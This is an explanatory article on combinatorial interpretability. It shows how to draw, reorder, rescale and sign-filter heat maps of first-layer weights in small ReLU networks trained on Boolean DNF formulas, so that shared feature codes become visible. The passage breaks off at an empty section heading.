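# Visualising shared feature codes in trained neural network weights

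## Weight matrices, Boolean tasks and shared codes

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are large tables of numbers. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets these numbers but don't write them by hand, and a printout usually means nothing to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of their research concerns activations, the values that arise inside a network while it processes an input. A smaller line of work studies the weights directly. Its basic picture is a heat map, a grid with one coloured cell per weight, usually blue for positive, red for negative and white for zero.

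A picture of a network's weights tends to look like noise, even when there are only a few hundred of them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and studied them. A regular pattern appeared once they placed related inputs side by side and separated the neurons by the sign of their effect on the output. The inputs to each feature (a property that the network computes) had matching weights on a particular set of neurons, called the feature's code, and different features shared neurons. The researchers call the method combinatorial interpretability because it sorts weights by sign and studies how the signs are arranged.

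The idea that one concept may be spread over many units is much older than the idea of feature codes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors in 1986. Feature codes add a proposal about how a network computes with concepts stored this way.

### The network and its weight matrix

The network has three stages. Its inputs x0, x1, x2 and so on are Boolean, which means that each is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). A single hidden layer of neurons processes them. One output unit then turns the results into a number between 0 and 1, which is the network's estimate that the answer is "true". Hidden neuron i computes

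hᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ W1ᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)

where W1ᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron i, bᵢ is the neuron's bias, and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the inputs have to overcome. The output is

y = σ(Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ + c)

where vᵢ is the output weight of neuron i, c is the output unit's own bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid equals one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 or 0 as z grows in either direction. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, use the same formula up to the final sigmoid, with an extra matrix in front of W1 to stand in for the earlier layers of a deep network.

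The heat maps show W1, the first-layer weight matrix. Each row lists the weights coming into one hidden neuron, and each column lists the weights going out of one input. With 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, a size that Adler and colleagues use, W1 has 256 entries.

Because each input is 0 or 1, the product of W1 and the inputs is the sum of the columns whose inputs are 1. So if columns 3 and 6 are identical, the hidden layer depends only on how many of x3 and x6 are 1, not on which. That count is all that is needed to compute the AND of the two, although being unable to distinguish them would be a defect for most other purposes.

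It also makes sense to look at signs before magnitudes. Multiplying a neuron's whole row and its bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, since ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The magnitudes in a row are therefore partly arbitrary, but such rescaling cannot change a sign.

### Why Boolean formulas

A clause is a group of variables joined by AND, such as (x3 AND x6), which is true only when both variables are 1. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses. For example,

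(x3 AND x6) OR (x2 AND x4) OR (x7 AND x9)

is true as soon as one of the three pairs is complete. In such a task the features are the clauses, and the network has to work out whether any of them holds.

A single neuron can compute a two-variable AND exactly. Take ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). With both inputs off, the sum is −1 and the neuron gives 0. With one on, the sum is 0 and the neuron again gives 0. With both on, it gives 1. Trained networks rarely arrive at such round numbers, and what they learn is a soft AND, with real-valued weights and some other threshold. ReLU(x3 + x6 − 0.6), for instance, gives 1.4 when both inputs are on and leaks 0.4 when only one is. The later layer then has to separate large values from small ones. For a clause of k variables with weights of 1, the exact threshold is k − 1, so it is 3 for four variables. (Bebchuk and Shavit give 1 as the exact threshold for their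 four-variable clauses, but with weights of 1 that is right only for pairs.)

These tasks are useful because the experimenter knows the features in advance, though they look far removed from anything people want a neural network for. Nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) cite a study in which researchers extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short. With a DNF formula, the list of features is the list of clauses, so the experimenter can check whether a pattern in the weights matches it. The experimenter can also vary the number of clauses while holding the network's size fixed, or the reverse, which is impossible when the features are unknown.

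Boolean tasks are far removed from what real models do. Adler and Shavit conjecture that Boolean logic may be a building block of more complex computation, for example in vision, where a network detects combinations of simpler features. But they acknowledge that structured Boolean functions do not fully capture the continuous character of modern models. Bebchuk and Shavit are blunter about their own work, comparing it to a cancer cure that works in mice.

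### A network built by hand

Adler and colleagues introduce codes with a hand-built network that computes the three clauses of the formula above. For (x3 AND x6), columns 3 and 6 of W1 both have a 1 in the rows of neurons 4 and 10, and these neurons have a bias of −1, so each computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The code of the clause is the set {4, 10}, and both neurons fire when x3 and x6 are both on.

One neuron would have been enough for that clause. The reason for using several becomes clear with the other two clauses, (x2 AND x4) and (x7 AND x9), whose codes share neuron 2. That neuron's row has a 1 in columns 2, 4, 7 and 9, so it computes

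ReLU(x2 + x4 + x7 + x9 − 1)

Neuron 2 correctly outputs 1 when x2 and x4 are on, and when x7 and x9 are on. But it also outputs 1 when x2 and x7 are on, although neither clause is then true. The same false positive occurs for x2 with x9, x4 with x7, and x4 with x9. Neuron 2's output alone can't distinguish these four cases from the two correct ones.

The other neurons in each code resolve the ambiguity. Suppose for simplicity that each code has two neurons. Then (x2 AND x4) and (x7 AND x9) each have one neuron of their own in addition to the shared neuron 2.

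| Inputs that are on | Neuron 2 | Own neuron of (x2 AND x4) | Own neuron of (x7 AND x9) | Neurons 4 and 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 2 |
| x2, x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x7, x9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A true clause produces a total of at least 2, and a false input produces at most 1. With an output weight of 10 on every neuron and an output bias of −15, the sigmoid output is about 0.993 for a total of 2 and 0.007 for a total of 1. This small network is right on every possible input, despite the shared neuron.

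If every code has k neurons and two codes share s of them, a true clause activates k neurons, while a false pair with one variable from each clause activates s. The margin is one neuron when k = 2 and s = 1. It grows to five when k = 6 and s = 1, so the network can tolerate less precise weights. If two clauses had the same code, s would equal k and a false pair would produce the same activation as a true one. Codes therefore have to differ, even though this network outputs only whether some clause is true, not which one.

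Longer codes do not prevent every error. For example, four clauses might have codes of six neurons each, with every pair of codes sharing one neuron and no neuron belonging to three codes. If one variable from each clause is on, no clause is true, yet all six shared neurons fire, as many as for a true clause. Shared codes work well only if few inputs are on at a time, a condition known as sparsity. Longer codes also overlap more. Two codes of length k placed at random among n neurons share k²/n neurons on average, which is 2.25 for k = 6 and n = 16. A layer of a given size can therefore hold only a limited number of codes.

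Neuron 2 is polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in computing several unrelated features. Polysemanticity is distinct from superposition, though people often mention them together. By Adler and Shavit's definition, a layer computes in superposition when it computes more features than it has neurons, for example 64 clauses on 32 neurons. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it, as in the hand-built network, which computes only three clauses and has more than three neurons.

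### From a construction to a hypothesis about training

Codes of this kind were first used in a proof. In 2024, Adler and Shavit asked how few neurons a network needs to compute many ANDs in superposition, and answered partly by constructing such a network.

In the simplest case, each input belongs to at most one AND, and the network is the same as the hand-built one except that its codes are random. The code for each AND is a random column of 0s and 1s, mostly 0s, which both of its inputs share. Every neuron has a bias of −1. On the neurons where the column has a 1, the two inputs add up to 2, 1 or 0, the bias turns this into 1, 0 or −1, and ReLU keeps only the 1.

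Random codes overlap, so some neurons fire falsely. The next step averages the results over each code. If a code has 20 neurons and one fires by accident, the average is 0.05, while a true AND gives an average of 1. Thresholding then removes the small values. For m′ ANDs, the full construction needs on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, and the paper proves that no network of this type can use far fewer.

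Adler and Shavit call these codes output channels because each one belongs to a result. They contrast them with an earlier scheme by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni, in which every input receives its own random code regardless of which ANDs it enters, and the network reads each AND from the neurons where its two inputs' codes happen to overlap. Output channels suit inputs that appear in few ANDs, and the 2024 proof switches to the other scheme for inputs that appear in more than about m′^(1/4) of them. With output channels, two inputs to the same AND have matching columns in a heat map if neither appears in any other AND. Under the earlier scheme, their columns would look as unrelated as any other two, so placing them side by side would reveal little.

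A construction shows what weights could do the job, but the proof gives little guidance on whether training finds them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a paper on a closely related toy problem, describes the 2024 work as a sparse construction with asymptotic error bounds, which describe how the error can grow as the problem gets large. These bounds do not settle what happens with 16 neurons. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error, and it has no built-in bias towards matching columns.

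The 2025 paper by Adler and colleagues turned the device into an empirical claim, the feature channel coding hypothesis. Their article for Red Hat, the software company where two of them work, explains the hypothesis in two parts. First, a network represents each feature by a particular set of neurons, which the article likens to a barcode. Second, to compute a new feature from earlier ones, the network maps the earlier features onto the new feature's set, and every neuron in that set does the calculation separately. The paper reports such codes in several small trained networks.

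The meaning of "code" varies in this literature. Bebchuk and Shavit use it for the pattern of signs that one neuron has on one clause's variables, and "feature-channel code" for the placement of such patterns across neurons. Here "code" always means the placement across the whole set of neurons. Which signs count as matching depends on the neuron's role. For an AND, a neuron that promotes a "true" output needs positive weights on all of the clause's variables, while a neuron that pushes the output towards "false" needs a different pattern.

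A version of the 2025 paper is listed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*. The listing doesn't include a track, so it is unclear whether this was a main-conference or a workshop paper. The new title is more modest, and Shavit (2026), in an MIT talk of the same name that April, likewise presented the method as a sandbox for understanding neural computation.

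### Codes and directions

Interpretability researchers more often describe a feature as a direction. The values of n hidden neurons on an input are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space, and the point moves in a feature's direction when that feature is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Adler and Shavit credit to Elhage and colleagues (2022), training produces directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A high-dimensional space has room for far more such directions than it has dimensions, so a layer could represent more features than it has neurons.

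The two descriptions are compatible in one respect, because every code defines a direction. When only x3 and x6 are on, the hand-built network's activations are 1 on neurons 4 and 10 and 0 elsewhere, and this vector of activations is the direction for (x3 AND x6). If two codes of length k share s neurons, the cosine of the angle between their directions is s/k, so the directions are nearly orthogonal exactly when the codes share a small fraction of their neurons. Two codes of two neurons that share one are 60 degrees apart, while two codes of six neurons that share one are about 80 degrees apart.

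Before the ReLU, the direction for each input to a clause is its column of W1. In the hand-built network, columns 3 and 6 are identical, so x3 and x6 share a direction. This is exactly right for computing their AND, even though the layer loses the difference between them. It would be a failure only if every feature were expected to have its own nearly orthogonal direction.

On this basis, Red Hat's article claims that the superposition hypothesis does not explain how networks compute features, and that feature channel coding is the first concrete explanation of how they might. The first claim is fair, but the second overstates the work's novelty. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had already given a concrete scheme for computing ANDs in superposition, and Adler and Shavit themselves credit it with introducing the problem. The 2025 paper could more safely claim to describe a mechanism that its authors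 then looked for and found in trained weights.

Directions are also more general than codes. A direction can have a different value on every neuron, with no natural cutoff for which neurons belong to it. A code needs such a cutoff, and it treats weights of 0.2 and 3 alike. Bebchuk and Shavit partly address this by also recording a margin, the size of the weakest weight in a correct sign pattern, which separates stable codes from those that a small change would destroy. Codes also depend on individual neurons, so rotating the activation space destroys them while preserving the angles between directions. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the AND takes place at individual neurons. This makes the dependence useful for describing computation, though it might seem a drawback for describing stored information.

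## Drawing the weight matrix and grouping its columns

The experimenter first trains the network until its error on test inputs is low, because the weights of a network that fails at its task may not contain a solution. The experimenter then draws W1 as a heat map, with the biases and output weights as two narrow strips beside it, and finally groups the columns of each clause's variables together.

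### The example network

Adler and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its task is a randomly generated formula in which every variable occurs exactly once:

(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR (x2 AND x6) OR (x0 AND x4) OR (x5 AND x12) OR (x7 AND x15) OR (x8 AND x10) OR (x1 AND x14)

They trained it for 2,000 passes (epochs) through 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 to minimise binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities.

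Limiting each input to between two and six true variables gives plenty of examples of both answers and keeps the inputs fairly sparse, which shared codes require. If a fair coin decided each variable instead, the chance that no clause held would be (3/4)⁸, or about 10%, and a network that always answered "true" would be right about nine times out of ten. With only two variables on, 8 of the 120 possible inputs make the formula true, and with six on, about 78% do.

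There are only 14,876 different inputs with two to six variables on, so 30,000 random draws contain many repeats, and most test inputs drawn the same way will also be in the training data. Low test error is therefore weak evidence that the network can generalise from a few examples, but it does show that the network computes the formula on nearly all inputs of this kind, which is enough for the picture.

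### The raw and sorted maps

Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) shows the successive maps of this network. The raw map has columns x0 to x15 and rows for neurons 0 to 15. It shows little except that neuron 2 barely takes part in the computation.

The sorted map shows the same 256 numbers with the columns in the order 3, 11, 9, 13, 2, 6, 0, 4, 5, 12, 7, 15, 8, 10, 1, 14. In many rows, the two cells of a pair have nearly the same colour and shade, so their weights are similar in size as well as sign. Before training, the weights were random, so columns 3 and 11 were no more alike than any other two.

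The partners do not fully agree, and in some rows they clearly differ. These rows belong to neurons with negative output weights, which a further step separates out.

The procedure also works for larger clauses. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) drew the same kind of map for a network with 16 inputs and four clauses of four variables each, so the columns form four blocks instead of eight pairs. They study unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained network, and each clause stands for one piece of knowledge.

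### Why reordering is harmless

Reordering the columns does not change the function the network computes. Neuron i receives the sum Σⱼ W1ᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Moving column 11 and its label next to column 3 only changes where one term appears in the sum.

In matrix notation, let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Reordering the inputs and the columns together gives

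(W1 Pᵀ)(P x) = W1 x

For the rows, let Q be another permutation matrix. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so applying it before or after a reordering makes no difference: ReLU(Qz) = Q ReLU(z). If the biases b and output weights v move along with the rows, then

(Qv)ᵀ ReLU(Q W1 x + Q b) = vᵀ QᵀQ ReLU(W1 x + b) = vᵀ ReLU(W1 x + b)

The labels, biases and output weights have to move too. If the columns moved but the inputs stayed in the old order, the network would multiply x11 by another variable's weights and compute a different formula.

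The raw order of the neurons is arbitrary, because a neuron's number reflects only which random starting weights it received. Sixteen neurons have 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion, and all of them describe the same network.

This freedom can mislead anyone who compares two networks row by row. Kodama and colleagues measured how far each unlearning method moved the weights by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. Two of their methods edited the existing network, and the average distances were at most 0.017. The third trained a new network from a random start to imitate the old one, and the distances were about 1. Kodama and colleagues conclude that the new network has a substantially different internal encoding. They may well be right, but a network with the same codes in a different row order could also produce a distance near 1.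 The comparison is informative only after someone has matched the neurons of the two networks.

### What rescaling does to the colours

Multiplying a neuron's row and bias by a positive number a and dividing its output weight by a also preserves the function, but unlike reordering, this rescaling changes the picture. It preserves the signs and the ratios between weights in the same row, so it is safe to compare two partner cells within a row, but not the darkness of cells in different rows, because each row could have had a different scale without affecting the output.

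One remedy is to multiply each row and its bias by the absolute value of the neuron's output weight. This is the same as choosing a = |vᵢ|, which turns every output weight into 1 or −1. Switching on input j then changes the sigmoid's input by the absolute value of the neuron's cell in column j, as long as the neuron is active both before and after the switch.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a different scale for its plots, in which every neuron's largest incoming weight has size 1. The invented neurons below have non-zero weights on only one pair of inputs, and they show how much the choice of scale matters.

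| Neuron | Raw weights | Output weight | Row times size of output weight | Largest weight set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| C | 0.04, −0.03 | 0.1 | 0.004, −0.003 | 1, −0.75 |

In a raw heat map, neuron A looks four times as strong as neuron B, although B's weights have twice the effect on the output. Neuron C, which does almost nothing, fades to white when the rows are scaled by the output weights, but appears in full colour when each row is scaled to a largest weight of 1. Scaling by the output weights is therefore better for judging which rows matter, and scaling each row to 1 is better for reading the pattern within a row already known to matter.

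The signs of the weights can also be ambiguous. If every input had exactly k variables on, adding t to all of a neuron's weights and subtracting kt from its bias would change nothing on these inputs, yet a large enough t would flip signs. When the number of variables on varies, the shift changes the sum by t times the difference between that number and k. Inputs with two to six variables on therefore rule out a shift that leaves every sum unchanged, but a narrower range would fix the zero point less firmly. Kodama and colleagues use a narrow range just above the clause size, so the sign of a weak weight in their maps deserves some caution. The shift doesn't affect the difference between two partners' weights, since both change by the same t.

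### Colours, cutoffs and idle neurons

The colour scale should have white exactly at zero and the same limit on both sides. Plotting programs often stretch the scale from the smallest value to the largest. If the weights run from −1 to 3, white then falls at 1, and a weight of 0.5 gets the faint red meant for negative weights. A single very large weight can also set the limit and make everything else look pale. Clipping the scale at, for example, the 95th percentile of the absolute weights restores the contrast, though the largest weights then all look equal. The biases and output weights usually need scales of their own.

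Gradient descent almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so sorting weights into positive, negative and zero requires a cutoff. Bebchuk and Shavit count a weight as a defect in a sign pattern if it has the wrong sign or its magnitude is below a cutoff τ. Take a neuron with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05 on a four-variable clause, where the expected pattern is four positives. It has no defects at τ = 0 and one at τ = 0.1. But multiplying the row by 10 raises the last weight to 0.5 and removes the defect without changing what the network computes. It is therefore better to fix the scale of the rows before applying the cutoff, and to check that the pattern doesn't depend on the exact value of τ.

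Some idle neurons are harder to spot than neuron 2. A row can have strong colours and still contribute little or nothing, either because its output weight is close to zero or because its bias is so negative that the neuron never fires. If the sum of the bias and the row's six largest positive weights is below zero, no input with up to six variables on can activate the neuron. Idle rows are best left out or marked, since their colours don't affect the answer.

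Adler and colleagues found that when a formula leaves out some variables, the columns for those variables end up with much smaller weights. Putting these columns together at one edge keeps them from interrupting the groups.

### Variables that occur in several clauses

The example formula uses every variable once, so each column has one natural place. In (x0 AND x1) OR (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), x1 is paired with three other variables, but its column can be next to only two of theirs.

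The usual solution is to widen the map and repeat the column of x1 in every clause that contains x1, as Bebchuk and Shavit do. The repeated columns need labels, because a reader who doesn't know they are copies may take their similarity for extra evidence.

When clauses share variables, column x1 should resemble column x0 on the neurons that serve their common clause, and column x2 on the neurons that serve another clause. It need not resemble either column over its whole length. A sorted map of such a formula can therefore look untidy even if every code is in place. Kodama and colleagues trained networks on formulas of this kind as well as on formulas with separate variables.

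### Does sorting put the answer into the picture?

One objection is that the experimenter arranges the columns according to the formula and then finds the formula in the arrangement. People easily see patterns in coloured grids, and labelling eight pairs on the map encourages them to look for matches.

Reordering can't create agreement between two columns, since it changes none of the numbers. It can only decide which agreements are easy to see. The real worry is that other groupings would look just as good, and this is easy to check. The variable x0 has 15 possible partners, the next unpaired variable has 13, and so on, so the number of ways to pair sixteen variables is

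15 × 13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 2,027,025

Only one of these pairings is the formula's. Of the others, 1,190,672 share no pair with it, which makes them the cleanest controls. The experimenter can draw maps for several of these wrong pairings, mix them with the map for the right one, and ask someone who doesn't know the formula to pick the map with the best-matched pairs. The same control works for four clauses of four variables, where there are 2,627,625 possible groupings.

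The raw map is a control of this kind. Its neighbouring columns form the pairs (x0, x1), (x2, x3) and so on, none of which is a clause, and it shows no comparable matching. A network with two outputs provides a more demanding control, because it had learned two real formulas that grouped the same variables differently. Adler and colleagues found that rows looked random when sorted by the clauses of the wrong formula.

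A score makes the comparison depend less on visual judgement. One possible score counts the cells in which partners have the same sign, using only neurons with positive output weights. Partners often have opposite signs in the other rows, so including those rows would partly cancel the effect. The score of a pairing is the sum of eight counts, one for each pair of columns. There are only 120 possible pairs of columns, so a computer can quickly score all 2,027,025 pairings. If the weights had nothing to do with the formula, the true pairing would be no more likely to come first than any other, and the probability of it coming first without ties would be about 1 in 2 million.

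This comparison is fairer than assuming that unrelated columns agree in half of their rows. If three quarters of the weights in a matrix are positive and their positions are random, two unrelated columns agree in 62.5% of rows. The wrong pairings use the same weights, so they account for this imbalance.

A good result in this control is informative because a network can be correct without having matching columns. For example, one neuron could have weights of 2 and −1 on x3 and x11, while another with the same bias and output weight had −1 and 2. Together they would respond identically to x3 and x11, even though the two columns differ in both rows. If the columns match clearly better under the true pairing than under the alternatives, the network has learned the formula in a particular way, in which both inputs of a clause have similar effects on individual neurons.

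But the control can't identify the logical operation. Swapping x3 and x11 leaves both (x3 AND x11) and (x3 OR x11) unchanged, so matching columns would be just as expected for a formula built from ORs. Telling the two apart requires the biases and the signs. Comparing pictures also can't show that the network relies on the matching weights, because that requires intervening on the weights.

It also matters that the pairing comes from the formula and not from the map. Even in a matrix of random numbers, the pairs in the best of all 2,027,025 pairings will agree well above the chance rate. Someone could find the groups without knowing the formula, but the result would need a separate test.

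### Earlier ways of arranging a network

Reordering a matrix to make its structure visible is older than the work on codes. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for networks that classify images. CNNVis groups similar neurons and displays their activations as a matrix, which it reorders with the Held–Karp algorithm so that clusters become visible. Held–Karp is guaranteed to find the best order, but its running time more than doubles with each item added, so it suits only small groups.

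Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, sorted hidden units by their relevance to a chosen output class. They started by noting that random initial weights give each unit an arbitrary role, which is also why the row order of W1 is arbitrary. To find the relevant units, they trained a second network on the activations of the first. Sorting the rows of W1 by output weight has a similar purpose but needs no second network, because the output weights of a single hidden layer can be read directly.

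Both of these methods use activations, so their pictures depend on the input data. The plots by Elhage and colleagues are closer to the maps of W1 because they show weights directly. Each plot has one bar per neuron, divided into one rectangle per weight. The height of a rectangle shows the size of the weight, its colour identifies the input, and negative weights extend below the axis. A neuron that responds to several inputs is easy to spot because its bar has several colours. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, and the researchers ordered the neurons by hand.

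Stacked bars work well when most weights are close to zero, as in their networks with 10 inputs and 5 neurons. With 16 inputs and few weights near zero, each bar would have up to 16 rectangles, each a different colour, and readers would have to search for the two variables in each clause. Giving both variables the same colour would help, but that uses the formula just as much as sorting the columns does.

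Elhage and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks for each of these plots and showed the one with the lowest error. They noted that networks selected this way show more structure than typical solutions. The same caution applies to a heat map of W1, which is more convincing if its caption gives the number of networks trained and the rule for choosing the one shown.

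## Filtering neurons by output sign and reading the codes

The sorted map of the 16-input network still mixes rows where partners have matching weights with rows where they often have opposite signs. The next step is to split it into one map of neurons with positive output weights and another of neurons with negative output weights. Adler and colleagues call these neurons positive and negative witnesses, because positive neurons provide evidence for the answer "true" and negative neurons for "false". In the map of positive neurons, the two columns of every pair look nearly identical in every row.

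### Why the output sign matters

Neuron i adds vᵢhᵢ to the final sigmoid's input. Its activation hᵢ comes out of a ReLU and is never negative, so vᵢhᵢ is either zero or has the same sign as vᵢ. Since the sigmoid is an increasing function, a neuron with positive vᵢ can never lower the network's estimate that the answer is "true", and a neuron with negative vᵢ can never raise it. This holds for every input, so the experimenter can sort the neurons by the sign of vᵢ without running the network.

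Sorting neurons by output sign helps because the same colour has opposite effects in the two groups. As long as neuron i stays active, switching on input j changes the sigmoid's input by vᵢ·W1ᵢⱼ. A blue cell therefore pushes the output towards "true" in a positive neuron's row and towards "false" in a negative neuron's row.

Rescaling a row can't move a neuron from one map to the other, because the scaling factor is positive. Reversing the signs of a row, its bias and its output weight would move the neuron, but it would also change the function, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). The sign of an output weight in a ReLU network is therefore not arbitrary.

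The bias still matters for interpreting that sign. Suppose a positive neuron computes ReLU(1 − x3) with an output weight of 1, so it adds 1 when x3 is off and 0 when x3 is on. On Boolean inputs, a constant of 1 plus a negative neuron that computes ReLU(x3) with an output weight of −1 has the same effect. Switching on x3 therefore counts against "true", even though the positive neuron's contribution is never negative. This can happen whenever a neuron is active by default and its inputs switch it off, so the biases should stay beside the filtered maps.

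### Activation functions that break the argument

The argument fails if a neuron's activation can be negative. For example, tanh, an older activation function, ranges from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's row, bias and output weight therefore doesn't change the network's output, so the sign of the output weight is arbitrary and so is any sorting based on it.

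Many language models use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) is about −0.27 at z = −1 and never falls below −0.28. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that language models use this dip. They selected neurons whose inputs to the activation function had a distribution far from a bell curve, and replaced only the negative values with zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

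Gated activation functions cause a bigger problem. In Llama and many other recent models, each neuron computes SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are sums of the same inputs with separate sets of weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that u can have either sign. When g is strongly positive, the neuron adds its output weights if u is positive and subtracts them if u is negative. Reversing the signs of both the output weights and the weights that produce u leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the output sign is arbitrary, as it is with tanh. To apply the filter to such a model, one would first have to determine which signs of g and u occur in practice.

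### How the training labels affect the split

The number of rows in each map depends partly on the training data. The 16-input network's training examples were equally likely to be "true" or "false". In later experiments with balanced data and four-variable clauses, about half of the neurons were positive. Adler and colleagues report that networks trained on 90% "true" examples have very few negative neurons, though they don't describe these experiments in detail.

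The gradient of the loss suggests why. Let t be 1 for a "true" example and 0 for a "false" one. The cross-entropy loss for an output y is

L = −t log y − (1 − t) log(1 − y)

Its derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input is y − t, and its derivative with respect to vᵢ is (y − t)hᵢ. A plain gradient step of size η therefore changes the output weight to

vᵢ + η(t − y)hᵢ

Since y lies strictly between 0 and 1, t − y is positive for a "true" example and negative for a "false" one. hᵢ is never negative, so a "true" example never lowers the output weight and a "false" example never raises it.

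Early in training, y is typically near one half, so each example on which the neuron is active changes its output weight by about ηhᵢ/2, up for "true" examples and down for "false" ones. If the neuron is equally active on both kinds of example, these changes cancel on average when the data are balanced. With 90% "true" examples, the average change is (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5)ηhᵢ = 0.4ηhᵢ, which drives output weights upwards, and some cross zero.

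This tendency doesn't fix the final proportion. As the network improves, t − y shrinks and the pushes fade. Adam also carries over part of its earlier steps, so a batch of "true" examples can still lower an output weight if "false" examples dominated the batches before it. Adler and colleagues consider a full explanation of the split an open problem. A map with very few negative neurons may reflect unbalanced data rather than the formula.

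### Reading the codes from the positive neurons

The code for a clause is the set of rows in the map of positive neurons where the weights in both of the clause's columns are positive. The code for (x3 AND x11) is {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, for (x9 AND x13) it is {0, 6, 8, 14}, and for (x5 AND x12) it is {6, 8, 9, 10, 15}. These codes differ in length, unlike those in the hand-built network.

| Clauses | Shared neurons | Overlap | Angle between codes |
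|---|---|---|---|
| (x3 AND x11) and (x9 AND x13) | 0, 6 | 2 | 66° |
| (x3 AND x11) and (x5 AND x12) | 6, 10, 15 | 3 | 57° |
| (x9 AND x13) and (x5 AND x12) | 6, 8 | 2 | 63° |

Each angle is between two codes, written as vectors with a 1 for every neuron in the code and a 0 for every other neuron. The angles are far from 90 degrees, so calling the codes nearly orthogonal would be an exaggeration in a network this small.

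Adler and colleagues say that training produces codes that don't overlap in too many rows, but these three codes provide little evidence that training limits overlap. Together they use nine neurons, so the network has at least nine positive neurons. It has at most 14 that matter, since neuron 3 is negative and neuron 2 is nearly idle. Placing codes of these lengths at random among nine neurons would give three pairwise overlaps that total about 8.2 on average. Among 14 neurons, the average total would be about 5.3. The actual total of 7 is between these two averages.

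Many of the neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 6 belongs to all three codes in the table, and neuron 4 serves four clauses: (x3 AND x11), (x0 AND x4), (x7 AND x15) and (x1 AND x14).

If every weight in a positive row were positive and equal, the neuron would respond to any two variables, whether or not they formed a clause. The negative weights, shown in red, prevent some of these errors. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on x3, −1 on x5 and a bias of −0.6 gives an unwanted output of 0.4 when only x3 is active, but outputs 0 when x5 is active too.

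### Why x3 and x4 do not add up to "true"

The variables x3 and x4 belong to different clauses, so the formula is false when only these two are on. Their columns are both positive in rows 0 and 4, whereas the columns for x3 and x11, the other variable in its clause, are both positive in six rows. If we simplify by setting the code weights and output weights to 1 and the biases to −1, the total is 6 when only x3 and x11 are on and 2 when only x3 and x4 are on.

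The hand-built network used a negative output bias to reject weak totals. The 16-input network has no output bias, so c = 0 and any total above zero gives an estimate above one half. If all its neurons were positive, it could never output "false". The negative neurons therefore have to outweigh the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. Adler and colleagues found that neuron 3 does this for x3 and x4.

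Row 3 has positive weights on both x3 and x4, so together they activate neuron 3 strongly, and the neuron's negative output weight makes this evidence for "false". The row's weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs and largely cancel. To continue the simplified example, let neuron 3 have weights of 1 on x3 and x4, a weight of −1 on x11, a bias of 0 and an output weight of −1.5.

| Inputs that are on | Positive neurons | Neuron 3 | Total | Estimate of "true" |
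|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x11 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |
| x3, x4 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.27 |

The clauses (x3 AND x11) and (x0 AND x4) allow four false pairs with one variable from each clause: x3 with x4, x3 with x0, x11 with x4, and x11 with x0. A negative neuron with opposite signs within both clauses has positive weights on both variables in only one of these pairs, so cancelling all four in this way takes at least four such neurons with different arrangements of signs.

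According to Adler and colleagues, the importance of negative neurons depends on the problem. It probably also depends on the network's lack of an output bias, and retraining the same network with an output bias would show how much.

### What the negative neurons detect

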